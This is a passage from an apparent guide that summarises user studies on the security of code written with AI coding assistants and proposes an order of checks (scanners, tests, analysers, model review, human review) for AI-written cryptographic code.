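People with the assistant wrote less secure encryption code, and some used trivial substitution ciphers. After adjustment for experience, the difference had a p-value of 0.018, which was above the researchers' threshold for significance of 0.01, set to allow for several tests.

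Nearly the same share of signing answers in both groups had weak randomness, so the result doesn't show that the assistant made this flaw more common. The group with fewer secure answers also had a larger share of unclear or unusable ones. Many people in both groups used a library that drew its random numbers from a poor source. One participant added a missing import to the assistant's code, wrote tests that passed, and submitted the code with the flaw still in it.

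On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those who wrote insecure encryption code, the average rating was 3.5 out of 5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, though the 2.0 may come from only two people. One participant wasn't sure whether a key had to be prime, but decided to "trust my AI for now".

Later experiments with better assistants found no significant loss of security. In the 2026 Copilot study, 44 professional developers each did one task with Copilot and one without. Copilot doubled the number of working programs for the Google login task, from 10 of 22 to 20 of 22. Mousavi and colleagues considered none of the programs in either group fully secure, but their standard was strict. For example, they counted failing to name a protocol version as a flaw, even though current versions of Java disable the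 outdated protocols by default.

Overconfidence was common with and without Copilot. Developers acknowledged that their code was insecure in only 3 of 44 self-assessments with Copilot and 8 of 44 without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They knew that the researchers would evaluate security, yet only two deliberately mentioned security to Copilot. One told Copilot to act as a security expert, and it wrote code that accepted any server's certificate, which it fixed when the developer asked it to double-check.

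For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) studied 159 developers, mostly freelancers, who built a small web application with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Among those whose programs worked, security scores averaged 2.07 out of 5 with the free version, 2.26 with the paid version and 1.81 without AI, but the differences weren't significant. More experienced programmers did somewhat better.

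Password storage was insecure in 40% of the working programs written without AI, compared with 17% of those written with the free version of Gemini and 20% with the paid one. A simple test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.006, or 0.03 after allowing for the five kinds of flaw in the study. Gemini probably helped with this well-known problem, though it made little difference to several others.

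None of these experiments asked people to review someone else's encryption code, so they don't show how many reviewers would notice the reused nonce in `seal`. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, found that assistants left security incomplete unless the engineer directed them otherwise. A reviewer who relies on the assistant to point out a problem may therefore not learn of it.

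### An order of checks

No published study has tested a complete sequence of checks on AI-written cryptographic code. The evidence on individual checks, and their cost, supports roughly this order:

1. Run a secret scanner and a pattern matcher before each commit. They take seconds, and the scanner has to act before a secret enters the version history.
2. Run tests made for these flaws. For `seal`, a test could replace the library's `encrypt` function with one that records each key and nonce and fails if a pair repeats. Another could hold the clock still and check that two calls produce different keys. These tests would catch both flaws.
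3. Run a data-flow analyser and, for Java, a tool such as CogniCrypt before merging the code. This takes minutes on a typical project.
4. Ask a language model to review the code, preferably a different one from the model that wrote it. Give it the functions that create and use each key, a list of specific mistakes to look for, and a second chance to check its own alerts.
5. Have a person review the remaining alerts and the design.

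The checks that are easy to run and repeat come first, so that people don't spend time on mistakes a program could have found. Each step is still needed when the one before it finds no problems. For example, Bandit would stop flagging `seal` as soon as the key came from `secrets.token_bytes(32)`, but the nonce would still be wrong.

The last step needs someone who knows how the application works and has the authority to delay its release. This person has to find out what each random value protects and which programs share a key, then decide how the team will replace that key and whether compatibility justifies keeping an older method. If the team accepts a known weakness, it should record who accepted it and why. Someone who built the application by prompting and can't answer these questions needs help from a person who can.

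The most important of these decisions in `seal` concerns the last line, which returns the key together with the encrypted report. This may be fine if the caller sends the key to a secrets manager. But if the caller saves all four values in one file, anyone who obtains the file can read the report, even after a developer has corrected the problems with both the key and the nonce.
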